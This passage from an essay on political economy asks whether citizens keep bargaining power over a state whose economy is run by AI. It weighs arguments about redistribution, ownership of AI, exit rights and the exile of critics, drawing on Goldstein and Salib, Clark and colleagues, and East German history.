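Goldstein and Salib reply that voters who lost their jobs would demand redistribution and, in a democracy, would get it. With money to spend, people would remain the economy's main customers. Tax policy could also spread ownership of AI, so the state would still depend on its citizens for revenue. Even if a single company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to tax it heavily or take it over.

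They also reject the comparison with Gulf oil states, whose money comes from abroad, because much of the income from AI would come from domestic production. But if AI systems run the factories and collect the taxes, that income becomes much more like oil money.

Redistribution keeps people fed, but it doesn't make the state need them. If the treasury pays a woman 20,000 a year out of taxes on AI, it saves 20,000 a year when she emigrates. Other people will spend that money, so shops won't lose sales either, which leaves her vote as her only source of influence.

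Broad ownership should do more, but how much depends on what people own. Clark and colleagues suggest that seventeenth-century English monarchs had to listen to merchants and wool producers because these groups, unlike great landowners, could hide or move their wealth. A data centre is more like a landed estate, because the government knows where it is and an owner who emigrates has to leave it behind. The owner could threaten to switch it off, but that would restrain the government only if it could not send its own machines to switch it back on.

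Goldstein and Salib's argument therefore depends mostly on votes, and there is some evidence that democratic elections can survive. Clark and colleagues argue that oil revenue helps dictatorships last but need not harm countries that were democratic before they had it, such as Norway, Canada and the United States. If AI revenue has the same effect, a country that is democratic when it automates may remain so. But those democracies all relied on human soldiers and officials, who might have refused to help cancel an election.

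The exit share could restore some of the lost leverage, because the enforcer would have to pay it even to someone whose work it considers worthless. Suppose the enforcer places no value on a woman's staying and has taken 100 from her, but would owe her a share of 120 if she left. If losing her home and friends would be as bad for her as losing 90, she would gain 30 by leaving. The enforcer would have to pay 120 to keep the 100, so it should give in. But if it could get her share valued at 90, she would gain nothing by leaving and it could ignore her. An honest valuation would therefore help even people who never intended to leave, as long as the enforcer kept its promise to pay.

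A ruler who needs people may stop them from leaving instead of listening to them, as East Germany did. People may therefore be freest to leave when nobody in power minds losing them.

### Letting the critics go

An enforcer that doesn't need anyone's work might be better off if its critics left. Clark and colleagues assume that a government always gains something when a citizen stays. But a critic whose work is worthless to the enforcer may cost it 10 in surveillance and rebuttals, in which case it would gain by paying her anything less than 10 to leave. East Germany treated the dissident singer Wolf Biermann more harshly in 1976, stripping him of his citizenship while he was on tour in the West.

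In East Germany this policy backfired because each departure encouraged others and the country needed its workers. An enforcer with automated factories wouldn't need them. Even if every critic who left inspired two more to follow, it could let them all go, until the only people remaining were content or couldn't bear to leave. It might then cite the lack of dissent as proof that it ruled by consent.

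The critics might be satisfied if they received a fair share and a decent place to live. But those who stayed for their families, and children born later, would be left with rules that nobody nearby was still trying to change. In *Spillovers from Voice and Exit*, Martin suggests one way earlier departures could help them. He compares exit to a network good, such as a telephone, which is worth more to each person when others have it too. Communities that left first could offer later leavers somewhere to go and advice on how to get there.

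Leavers can also keep criticising the enforcer from outside. East German emigrants often joined organisations in West Germany that had information and resources for people trying to leave. An exit guarantee could protect such criticism and help by allowing letters, broadcasts and visits in both directions. It should also bar the enforcer from requiring a community's members to keep quiet about the mainland in exchange for being left alone.

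The guarantee could also make departure less final. A critic who may return within ten years doesn't have to choose between her own safety and her country's future, and the enforcer can't be sure that she is gone for good. She could also keep her vote for part of that time. If the 12 emigrants had voted by post, the curfew would have ended by 55 votes to 45. The 45 could fairly object that the emigrants no longer had to live with the result, so the right to vote might lapse after one election. Granting this right would not constrain an enforcer that held no elections.
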